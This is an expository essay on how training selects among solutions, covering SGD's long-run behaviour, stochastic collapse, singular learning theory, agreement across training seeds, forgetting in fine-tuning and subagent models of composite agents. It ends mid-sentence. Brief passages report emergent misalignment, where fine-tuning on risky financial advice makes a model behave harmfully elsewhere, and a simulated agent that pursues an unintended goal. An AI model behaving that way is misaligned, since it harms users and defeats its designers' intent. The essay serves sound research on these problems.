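Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, applied the theory of Freidlin and Wentzell, which also underlies Young's trees. They assign each path through the parameters a number called its action, which is higher if the path needs less probable errors. If the errors are Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, a path moving with velocity *v* accumulates action at the rate |*v* + ∇*f*|²/(2σ²). Following the gradient downhill (*v* = −∇*f*) adds no action. Retracing that path uphill (*v* = ∇*f*) adds action at the rate 2|∇*f*|²/σ², while the loss rises at the rate |∇*f*|². Climbing therefore adds 2/σ² to the action for each unit of increase in the loss.

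Suppose σ² = 1 and there are two minima, X with a loss of 0.05 and Y with a loss of 0.06, separated by a saddle with a loss of 0.11. The resistance to leaving X is 2 × (0.11 − 0.05) = 0.12, and the resistance to leaving Y is 2 × (0.11 − 0.06) = 0.10. The energy of a critical set is the lowest total resistance of any tree leading to it. X therefore has an energy of 0.10, the resistance of the path from Y, and Y has an energy of 0.12.

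The main theorem is that, for small step sizes η, the share of time SGD spends near a critical set is roughly proportional to e^(−energy/η). If X has an energy 0.02 lower than Y, the odds of finding the parameters near X rather than Y are e^(0.02/0.01), or about 7 to 1, at a step size of 0.01. At a step size of 0.001, they are e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸ to 1. The theorem determines only the exponent, so an additional factor of ten could reverse the 7 to 1 odds but not the odds at the smaller step size.

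Azizian and colleagues also prove that SGD spends an exponentially small share of its time away from critical points, and that it spends less time near each saddle or hilltop than near some minimum. The saddle between X and Y has an energy of 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. At a step size of 0.01, SGD spends about 160,000 times as long near X as near the saddle.

If the Gaussian noise is the same everywhere, a set's energy is 2*f*/σ² plus a constant, so the set with the lowest loss has the lowest energy. But in general, the lowest-energy set depends on the noise as well as the loss. Azizian and colleagues consider a model, based on measurements in deep networks, in which the variance of the noise is proportional to the loss and is larger in directions where the loss curves more steeply. With one parameter, if the variance is the curvature *h* times the loss, the energy needed to climb from a loss of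 *a* to a loss of *b* is (2/*h*) ln(*b*/*a*). The depth of a valley therefore affects this energy only through a logarithm, and a flat valley is hard to leave because there is little noise in it.

| | Sharp minimum | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the minimum | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Curvature *h* | 4 | 1 |
| Cost of climbing to a ridge with loss 0.2 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

SGD would spend most of its time at the flat minimum, even though its loss is twice as high.

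### Time, step size and missing noise

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) prove in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* that SGD takes roughly e^(*E*/η) steps on average to reach the lowest loss. The exponent *E* depends on the starting point and on the valleys and ridges that SGD may encounter.

For a run that starts at Y, the barrier it must climb to leave, *E*, is 0.10. Leaving therefore takes about 22,000 steps at a step size of 0.01, but about 3 × 10⁴³ steps at 0.001. As with the 12 players, there is a trade-off, because the smaller step size makes X almost certain in the long run but unreachable in practice.

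Valleys that aren't on the way can also lengthen the wait. If there is a third minimum with a loss of 0.055, on the other side of Y from X and behind a ridge with a loss of 0.10, SGD can easily fall into it, because that ridge is lower than the one leading to X. To reach X, SGD then has to climb from 0.055 to 0.11 overall, so *E* rises to 0.11 and the average wait at a step size of 0.01 rises to about 60,000 steps. In general, the average wait depends on the hardest trap to escape among those SGD is likely enough to fall into.

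Azizian and colleagues tested this prediction on a function with two parameters and three minima, starting 500 runs from the middle minimum at each step size. The average wait grew exponentially with 1/η, and a line with the predicted slope fitted the data almost as well as the best-fitting line. The researchers added the Gaussian noise themselves, so the experiment supports the formula but doesn't show that it describes real networks.

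The wait is much shorter if the landscape has no local minima besides the global ones. *E* is then zero, and the wait grows more slowly than exponentially as the step size shrinks. Some kinds of network have this property under certain conditions. But if all the minima have the same loss and the noise is equal everywhere, they have the same energy, so the theorem doesn't predict which one training will favor. It also treats a connected set of minima as a single state, and doesn't predict where in a long, flat valley the parameters will be.

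The theorem about long-run shares also assumes a constant step size, whereas many training runs reduce it over time. If the step size shrinks to zero at a suitable rate, SGD settles at one critical set. Azizian and colleagues point out that where it settles then depends crucially on where it starts, and they know of no general description of the long-run distribution. Such training can therefore retain the path dependence that a constant rate of mistakes removes.

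Both theorems assume that the noise acts in every direction, but minibatch noise cannot do this if the network has at least as many parameters as training examples. Minibatch noise comes from differences between individual examples' gradients and their average. With *N* examples, those differences span at most *N* − 1 dimensions, so a network with a million parameters trained on 50,000 examples has at least 950,001 dimensions without noise at any given point. The 2024 paper checks its other noise conditions for minibatch training but not this one. The 2025 paper lists this condition as satisfied, which can be true only if there are more examples than parameters. The noiseless directions change as the parameters move, so SGD might still reach every basin, but the theorems do not cover that case.

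The noise can vanish at a perfect fit. If both examples in the one-parameter network had a loss of ½(*w* − 1)², both gradients would be zero at *w* = 1, and SGD would stop there. In the model where noise is proportional to loss, the barrier to leaving a minimum goes to infinity as its loss approaches zero. Azizian and colleagues cite a related result by Wojtowytsch, that a continuous-time approximation of SGD concentrates in the long run on a smooth set of global minima if the noise vanishes there.

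### Collapse onto simpler networks

Noise can also vanish where the fit is poor. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) study invariant sets, which are regions of parameter space that SGD can never leave once it enters, whatever the minibatches or step size. These sets resemble conventions in a population that makes no mistakes.

Some of these sets come from the way networks are built. A neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed function. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every minibatch changes them by the same amount, so they remain identical. A neuron whose weights are all zero also stays that way if its function turns zero into zero. In both cases, a smaller network could compute the same function. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 200 invariant sets in which one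 neuron vanishes and 9,900 in which two neurons coincide.

Near an invariant set, the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from the set, and this can pull SGD inwards. Suppose each step multiplies the distance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average distance doesn't change, but one step of each kind leaves 0.75 of the original distance, so a typical run approaches the set. If the loss falls as the parameters move away from the set, the gradient pushes SGD outwards, and the result depends on whether this push is stronger than the inward pull from the noise.

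Chen and colleagues work through an example with one parameter θ and the loss ¼(θ² − μ)². With μ = 1, the loss has minima at −1 and 1 and a peak at 0. The noise is ζθ, so it vanishes at the peak. The parameter keeps varying around one of the minima if ζ² is below 2, but it collapses onto the peak if ζ² is above 2, even though the loss is higher there than anywhere else between the minima.

Collapse onto a peak, unlike stochastic stability, requires enough noise and disappears when the step size is small. Training also has no counterpart to the population's regular movement between conventions, because the noise that would carry the parameters back out has vanished. With thousands of invariant sets, the starting point and chance may determine which neurons merge.

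Chen and colleagues trained two standard image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, to look for collapse. Many layers ended with large groups of neurons that had nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights as one another. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. In the theory, noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the minibatch size, so smaller minibatches should also increase collapse. In the experiments, though, minibatch size had a more complicated effect.

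They also use collapse to explain why a long period at a high learning rate can improve a network even after its loss has stopped falling. In their simplified linear model, a pattern of strength *s* in the data collapses if *s* is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate. With ζ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 suppresses patterns weaker than 0.05, while a rate of 0.01 suppresses only those weaker than 0.005.

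Suppose the network has barely begun to learn a pattern with strength 0.03. At the higher learning rate, the logarithm of the pattern's learned strength typically falls by 0.1 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.04 per unit of time, where a unit is 1/η steps. After 2,000 steps, the learned strength has shrunk by a factor of about 3,000. When the learning rate drops to 0.01, the logarithm starts to rise by 0.05 per unit of time, so the pattern needs about 16,000 steps to regain the lost strength. If weak patterns are mostly noise in the training data, this delay helps the network perform better on new examples.

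In the image networks, training longer at a learning rate of 0.1 before dropping to 0.01 left fewer independent neurons and led to higher final accuracy. The experiments show that the neuron count and accuracy changed together, but the causal explanation comes from the linear model. Chen and colleagues also use a continuous-time approximation of SGD, and for networks with many parameters, they give a condition that is sufficient for collapse but not necessary.

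### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives another reason why simple solutions might win. It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every parameter setting instead of moving from one setting to the next. After *n* examples, the learner multiplies each probability by e^(−*nL*), where *L* is the average loss at that setting, and rescales the results to add up to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior.

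To compare two regions, we add up the unscaled probabilities in each. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. As Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues explain in *You Are What You Eat* (2025), the free energy of a region around a minimum is, for large *n*, approximately

*nL* + λ log *n*.

Here *L* is the loss at the minimum, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures the solution's complexity. It describes how quickly the volume of parameter settings with nearly the minimum loss shrinks as the allowed gap in loss narrows. After *n* examples, most of a region's probability is at settings whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the minimum. Their volume is roughly *n*^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log *n*. For one parameter *w* with loss *w*², the loss is within 1/*n* of the minimum when |*w*| is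 below *n*^(−1/2), so λ is ½. For the flatter loss *w*⁴, |*w*| only has to be below *n*^(−1/4), so λ is ¼.

Now compare a simple solution with a loss of 0.02 and λ = 10 to a complex one with a loss of 0 and λ = 100. Using natural logarithms, their free energies are:

| Examples *n* | Simple solution | Complex solution | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89 | 691 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 292 | 921 | Simple |
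| 40,000 | 906 | 1,060 | Simple |
| 60,000 | 1,310 | 1,100 | Complex |
| 100,000 | 2,115 | 1,151 | Complex |

The free energies are equal when *n*/log *n* = 90/0.02 = 4,500, which gives *n* ≈ 48,600. Because probability depends exponentially on free energy, the learner switches abruptly. At 40,000 examples, the odds in favour of the simple solution are about e¹⁵⁴ to 1, and at 60,000 they are about e²¹⁰ to 1 against it. The formula omits smaller terms that could shift the crossover, including the effect of the initial probabilities.

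The formula can also rank solutions with the same loss. If one has λ = 10 and another has λ = 12, the odds after 10,000 examples are about 10,000², or 100 million, to 1 in favour of the simpler solution, the one with λ = 10. The large-deviations theorem with equal noise would give both the same energy. But solutions that differ only in which neuron does which job have the same loss and the same λ, so free energy does not favour any of them if swapping neurons leaves the initial probabilities unchanged.

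### From the Bayesian learner to SGD

The free-energy formula is a theorem about Bayesian learners that holds under technical conditions. To apply it to training, we also have to assume that SGD moves between solutions over more steps as the posterior does when the number of examples grows. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues distinguish the theorem from this hypothesis, noting that SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameters most probable under the posterior.

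One reason for doubt is that a Bayesian learner considers every region at once, so it can shift probability from one valley to another however high the ridge between them. SGD has to cross that ridge or find a way around it, and the results on convergence time show how long a crossing can take. A solution might therefore persist in training long after the posterior has shifted away from it.

Some evidence supports the hypothesis. In work cited by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, Liam Carroll and others trained small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a linear relationship from examples in the input. As the free-energy formula predicts, SGD first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher λ.

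However, other mechanisms can produce the same order. Simple linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first, even under gradient descent without noise. To support the Bayesian hypothesis specifically, an experiment would have to show that λ predicts when a transition happens or which solution training reaches, beyond what learning speed explains.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

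*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The theorem replaces loss with regret, the difference between the policy's expected reward and the best possible one, and replaces examples with trajectories, records of complete episodes. The agent may have produced these trajectories under earlier policies, so the theorem reweights each one according to how likely the policy under consideration is to produce it.

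The free energy is again approximately *n* times the regret plus λ log *n*, so a simple policy with higher regret can have lower free energy than a complex one until *n* is large enough. The theorem requires that no trajectory earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting state. This holds if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails for a bet on a fair coin that pays 1 or 0, because the best average is 0.5 and a winning trajectory earns 1. The crossover argument depends on policies at local minima with higher regret, and these must also satisfy a condition on the variance of the estimated regret.

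Elliott and colleagues tested the predictions on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The reward for reaching the cheese falls with every step, by 2% in their main setting. In that setting, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random location in the other 60%. They trained a deep network with a standard gradient method and estimated λ at several points during training. The table gives averages over 25 runs.

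| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell sharply and λ rose at each transition, as the researchers had predicted. They chose this setting because it produced two transitions most often, so it shows the pattern at its clearest. A mouse that stopped training at stage 2 would keep going to the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Elliott and colleagues therefore suggest that a preference for simple policies could leave an agent pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend.

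When the reward fell by only 1% per step and the cheese had a random location in 60% or 70% of episodes, the mouse always skipped stage 2 and went directly from stage 1 to stage 3. We can use the estimates of λ to see when a Bayesian learner would do the same. Moving from stage 1 to stage 2 raises λ by 98, and moving from stage 1 to stage 3 raises it by 300, so the learner passes through stage 2 only if that stage removes more than about a third of the regret that stage 3 would remove. When the reward falls more slowly, taking the shortest route to the corner brings a smaller gain over wandering there, so the learner is more likely to skip stage 2. But a smaller gain also makes gradient descent less likely to move to stage 2, so we can't tell from the skipping whether the network was behaving like a Bayesian learner.

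During the second half of stage 3, the estimated λ gradually fell while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. SGD was apparently moving towards simpler ways of representing the same policy. This drift is more relevant than the earlier transitions to how SGD selects among equally good solutions, because lower regret cannot explain it. The drift fits the Bayesian account, though an attraction towards simpler subnetworks like the one Chen and colleagues describe might also produce it. Elliott and colleagues regard the exact relationship between the posterior and SGD as an open problem.

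## How far separately trained models agree

The theory of SGD doesn't settle whether two training runs will reach the same solution. Researchers can test this by training a network several times with different random seeds and everything else unchanged. The seed determines the initial parameters, the order of the data, or both. Training is highly path-dependent if such small changes can greatly alter the final model's behavior, especially on inputs unlike its training data. Some training recipes may be far more path-dependent than others.

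If path dependence is high, a model's properties halfway through training tend to last, so early tests and corrections are useful, but a second run may turn out differently. If path dependence is low, runs resemble each other, but later training may undo early corrections, and early test results may no longer hold.

Two networks with the same loss can still differ in other ways. For example, both may add numbers of up to 35 digits perfectly, while only one can add 40-digit numbers. Even if both can add the longer numbers, their internal structures may differ.

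### Two clusters from one recipe

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2026) trained hundreds of small transformers on addition and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, but the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually. If researchers train only one network at each size, a skill can therefore seem to appear at a fixed size when only the odds of learning it have changed.

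Training a large model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so for their next experiment the researchers took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random parameters, then resumed training the whole network. The training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They repeated this 80 times for each mix.

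| Parameters | Share of MMLU in the data | Scores on MMLU across 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Above 20% | All around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or more |

Guessing among four answers scores 25% on average, so a model near 0% isn't giving answers in the required format. The clusters therefore differ mainly in whether a model has relearned the format, not in how much it knows. All the runs started with the same lower layers, so the experiment leaves out any differences that arise earlier in training.

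The two clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU questions, so they weren't just a product of scoring answers as right or wrong. But the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so anyone comparing only that loss would have concluded that the runs agreed.

A third experiment is closer to a choice between conventions. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, either moving the main auxiliary verb or moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules differ on a sentence such as "My unicorn that can sing does move", where only the first rule gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn that can sing move?" The training data also included sentences that favoured one rule or the other. When 90% of these favoured the correct rule, networks with three layers clustered around 70%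 accuracy on the sentences that distinguish the rules. Networks with six layers followed one rule more consistently but differed more in which rule they followed, with most runs scoring 100% and some scoring 0%. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all of the added sentences favoured the correct one.

### Different outcomes or different timing

Some runs may differ only because they haven't finished learning. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed the training of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to recognise that a sequence of numbers was repeating and supply the next number. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some of the smaller models never did.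 The successful runs learned it suddenly and at different times, and the larger models learned it earlier on average.

The jump coincided with a change in attention patterns, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier word when it predicts the next. To test whether the new patterns accounted for the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues imposed the patterns of 16 attention heads from just after the jump on the model's previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement.

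Random timing can produce two clusters of runs even if every run would eventually learn the same thing. Suppose a small model has a constant chance of learning a skill at each step and takes 150,000 steps on average. After the 143,000 steps of Pythia's training, about 39% of runs still won't have learned it. If a larger model takes 50,000 steps on average, only about 6% won't have, so the chance of learning the skill before training ends rises with size.

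This explanation works less well for the networks that learned the wrong grammatical rule. Their rule already fits the training questions, so further training needn't replace it.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five seeds at each of the same five Pythia sizes in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They measured agreement throughout training using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of distribution *q* from distribution *p* is the average of ln(*q*/*p*) over outcomes drawn from *q*, and it is zero only if the two are identical.

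| Training steps | What happens to the models' predictions |
|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | All are close to uniform, so they agree without having learned anything |
| 16 to 256 | They become more alike as the models learn how common each word is |
| 256 to 2,000 | They move apart as the models begin to use context |
| After 2,000 | They slowly become more alike again, faster in larger models |

The loss falls throughout training, so models can improve while becoming less alike. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they started. Predictions of rare words end up further apart than at the start, while predictions of common words agree much better.

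Larger models can still differ across training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares models with 1.3 billion parameters trained with eight random seeds, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy on standard tests varied greatly, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the initial parameters changed. Perplexity, a measure based on loss, was relatively stable.

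### What makes a network forget its starting point

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of a network's initial random parameters and measured how much this affected its final accuracy. They trained a nine-layer image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, the network reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images from every starting scale, but its accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest scale to 58.6% for the largest.

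| Training recipe, with minibatches of 128 | Accuracy gap between starting scales (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a penalty on large parameters | 0.3 |
| Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| A well-tuned SGD recipe | 0.0 |

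At the lowest learning rate, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the gap. Das and colleagues argue that the noise in SGD removes the influence of the starting scale at a rate proportional to the square of the learning rate, divided by the minibatch size. By this measure, a tenfold increase in the learning rate removes that influence a hundred times faster, while training for 5,000 passes gives the noise only about 17 times as long to act.

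With too little noise, the starting point can still influence a model when training ends, just as it can influence a population for a long time when mistakes are rare. But changing the scale of the starting weights is a large, deliberate change, so a training setup that removes its effect might still leave differences between random seeds.

### Similar structure across seeds

Other studies find that separate runs develop similarly. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters from four seeds, changing both the initial parameters and the order of the data. They estimated how strongly each of the 16 attention heads promoted or suppressed each of many tokens in context, then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar profiles near each other.

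The four maps were very similar in overall shape and in how they developed, with some smaller differences. The same types of token, such as the ends of words or repeated phrases, tended to appear in the same regions. The maps show that the models' heads do similar sets of jobs, but not whether the same-numbered head does each job in every model, because renumbering a model's heads wouldn't change the distances between profiles.

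Runs can also share a temporary mistake. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines nine Pythia models with 160 million parameters. Three vary the overall seed, three the data order and three the initial parameters. All nine temporarily did worse than chance on a task involving a repeated name, and their lowest accuracies ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. Replacing the second occurrence of the name with a different name improved the result in every run, which suggests that the mistake had a similar cause each time.

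Small numbers of runs can miss a less common outcome, however. If one run in ten ends differently, four runs will all end the same way 66% of the time, and ten runs will 35% of the time. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that different types of training data have broadly consistent effects across seeds, except in one of the Pythia runs with 410 million parameters, where learning failed.

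Most of these networks are also tiny by current standards. *PolyPythias* (2025), the source of the repeated Pythia runs, provides ten seeds only for models of up to 410 million parameters, and none of the studies above repeats the full pretraining of a model with more than 1.3 billion. Larger models often agree more, but the grammar experiment shows that they don't always, so extrapolating to the largest current systems is risky.

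### Similar answers from different companies

Models from different companies can give similar answers despite many differences in their training. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 language models, 25 of them in detail, using 100 open-ended requests. Answers from different models had average similarities in meaning of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the highest score. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

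Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the agreement, because two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains after allowing for this effect. In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of the answers about time mentioned a river, but the sample also included many less common metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues increased the variety just by changing the prompt. Neither study compares the models with people, who might also mention rivers.

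The remaining similarity may come from shared training data rather than from training selecting one of several equally good solutions. Companies may use overlapping data or train on text that other companies' models wrote. Their models might then agree in the way that two people from the same country agree on which side of the road to drive on.

### A search for alternative solutions

A more direct test is to look for different solutions to one training task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues did this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated areas too. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, to give risky financial advice. If the model could learn to give this advice without becoming harmful elsewhere, a different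 training schedule might lead it to that solution.

The researchers varied how the learning rate changed during training, including schedules that repeatedly lowered and raised it. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions. The largest difference in behaviour among these pairs was small, and it shrank as they sampled more answers, so much of it was probably measurement noise.

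The search therefore found no strong alternative, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the runs may have reached the same minimum or different minima that all produce misalignment. They also cite earlier work in which training reached broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one area, which suggests that the narrow solution exists but is harder to find. Every run in the schedule experiment started from the same model, so the results don't show whether separately pretrained models would agree.

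### Choosing the nearest solution

In some kinds of fine-tuning, the starting model helps determine which solution training reaches. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compare two methods in *RL's Razor*. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates answers from another source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and learns from the rewards they receive. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that, among equally good solutions, on-policy learning favours the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

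Suppose a network has to say whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of a 4. The network initially answers 4 with probability 60%, 2 with probability 20%, and an odd digit otherwise. The final models in this table are all perfectly accurate on the image:

| Final probability of answering 4 | Final probability of answering 2 | KL divergence from the starting model |
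|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 100% | 1.61 |

If we discard the odd answers and rescale the rest, we get the first row, which has the lowest divergence of any perfectly accurate model. On-policy learning resembles this because the model can reinforce only correct answers it already gives. Supervised fine-tuning could lead to any row, depending on the labels.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that learning from rewards of 0 or 1 converges to the nearest perfect solution if the possible models form a convex set and certain other conditions hold. Their proof treats learning as a series of idealised projections, and real updates may behave differently. For example, if each gradient step adjusts a separate score for each digit, the score for 4 rises faster than the score for 2 because the network already answers 4 more often. The final probability of answering 4 is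 then above 75%, so the initial preference grows.

For their experiment on the same parity task, they first trained a small network on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on parity and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning with arbitrary correct labels. When they plotted forgetting against the KL divergence from the original network on the parity task, both methods fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% in experiments with language models. These figures measure how well KL divergence predicts forgetting, not how reliably reinforcement learning finds the nearest solution.

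The proof and the best predictor of forgetting also use different KL divergences. The one minimised in the proof averages over the new model's answers, as in the table above, while the one with an R² of 0.96 averages over the original model's answers. The divergence used in the proof predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the parameters moved did much worse, at 0.34 to 0.58.

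The researchers then calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of solution mattered more than the training method. They compared four training methods on a science task. The two that used the model's own answers kept it closer to the original, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. The language models had 3 billion parameters, and a robot-control model had 7 billion.

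### Competing explanations for forgetting

Later studies mostly agree that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, but they don't agree on why. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested language models with up to 8 billion parameters and also attributed the difference to training on the model's own answers. In their account, a model's existing abilities and its new task are separate peaks in a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning can move one peak while leaving the other in place, whereas supervised fine-tuning takes probability from the old peak to cover the new task. When they simulated a model with only one peak, it forgot less with supervised fine-tuning. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most of their experiments.

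*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) instead attributes the extra forgetting to style. Even correct supervised examples can teach a model to prefer one correct answer over another, and in a simple linear model this disrupts earlier learning. This would explain why arbitrary labels do harm in the parity task, though the analysis covers only single-token answers.

Distance from the starting model may also predict forgetting only partly. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes a small experiment with two fine-tuned models that had moved almost equally far by another measure of distance. One retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise reports that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting, and finds that reinforcement learning preserves more of the internal circuits behind earlier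 abilities. A model can also stay close to its original behaviour on the new task while changing elsewhere. *RL Forgets!* (2026) argues that limiting KL divergence on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new data resemble the old.

### Reliable selection that preserves history

These disputes are about why models forget, so training could still reliably select the nearest solution. But that rule would not make separately trained models agree. Suppose a second network starts with the preferences reversed, answering 2 with probability 60% and 4 with probability 20%. Its nearest perfect solution is to answer 2 with probability 75%, while the first network's is to answer 4 with probability 75%. Both networks follow the same rule and learn the task perfectly, but each keeps its original three-to-one preference.

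Under stochastic stability, the 12 players in the running example spend most of the long run at B wherever they start, so we can predict the surviving convention without knowing their history. To predict the nearest solution, however, we need to know the starting model, including any preferences it acquired by chance during pretraining. Fine-tuning one model repeatedly could then give nearly identical results, while fine-tuning models from different pretraining runs gave different ones. Experiments that vary only the fine-tuning seed or schedule can't detect this difference, because they keep the pretraining run fixed.

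## Whether training would settle the internal conventions of a composite agent

Two training runs could produce models that behave alike on every test but divide control differently among their internal parts. These divisions matter only if the network has parts that behave like players in a game. Even if it does, and training always leads to the same division, we may still need to know the system's history to predict what it will do.

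### Which parts count as players

A player has aims and responds to what the other players do. A layer of a neural network doesn't choose its own updates during training, because the optimiser changes it using the loss of the whole network. So the usual argument for internal agents is only that some systems behave *as if* they contained several agents.

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a committee that changes its pizza order only if every member agrees. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, so the committee won't swap either pizza for the other. It isn't wasting money, but its choice depends on which pizza it already has. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences don't go in a circle. He expected competition or evolution to remove behaviour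 that others can exploit, but saw no reason for either to remove path dependence.

Wentworth changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), after Nate Soares convinced him that such committees miss opportunities. Suppose John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni. They would do better to agree in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto, with probabilities that leave them with anchovy as often as before. If this turns 10 mushroom pizzas in every 100 into pepperoni, both gain. Once they have made every agreement of this kind, a single utility function (a number for each outcome, where higher means better) describes their choices.

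In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker sees no competitive pressure against path dependence, while the other expects powerful AI systems not to pass up free gains. A composite agent can sometimes avoid missing such gains without adopting a single utility function. A committee that knows a pepperoni offer is coming can agree to accept anchovy now and swap it for pepperoni later, without settling its other preferences. A committee that can't foresee the offer has no reason to make this agreement. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that SGD could make up for the missing foresight, but SGD can respond only to missed opportunities that occur in training and lower the reward. The subagents would also have to bargain over which utility function to adopt, so the resulting agent could be coherent and still hard to predict.

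A network's behaviour can be described as the combined output of several parts, but those parts need not exist inside the network. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) treat each part as a probability distribution over outputs. To combine the parts, they raise each one's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply them together and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time. Two equally weighted parts that would say "yes" 90% and 20% of the time produce this result, because their odds are 9 and ¼, and the square root of 9 × ¼ is 1.5, the odds for 60%. Parts at 80% and 36% also produce it. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution in which every output is possible can be split into any number of different parts, and they caution that these need not match circuits in a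 real model.

Training might produce real internal divisions for several reasons. A network that has to act quickly could prepare two plans in parallel and choose between them at the last moment. Training might find several small circuits for separate goals more easily than one large circuit that handles them all. A model that predicts people might simulate them, and an internal critic might catch mistakes. But a circuit that checks arithmetic performs a function without having an aim of its own, and calling it an agent may not help us understand it. It would be more like a player if it adapted to changes in other parts of the network in ways that served its own aim, even when that lowered the shared reward.

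### A fast part and a careful part

Suppose a system does have two such parts, a fast one that answers immediately and a careful one that checks first. It works in sessions of ten tasks. The user picks the part that does the first task, choosing each half of the time, and the parts then follow one of two rules:

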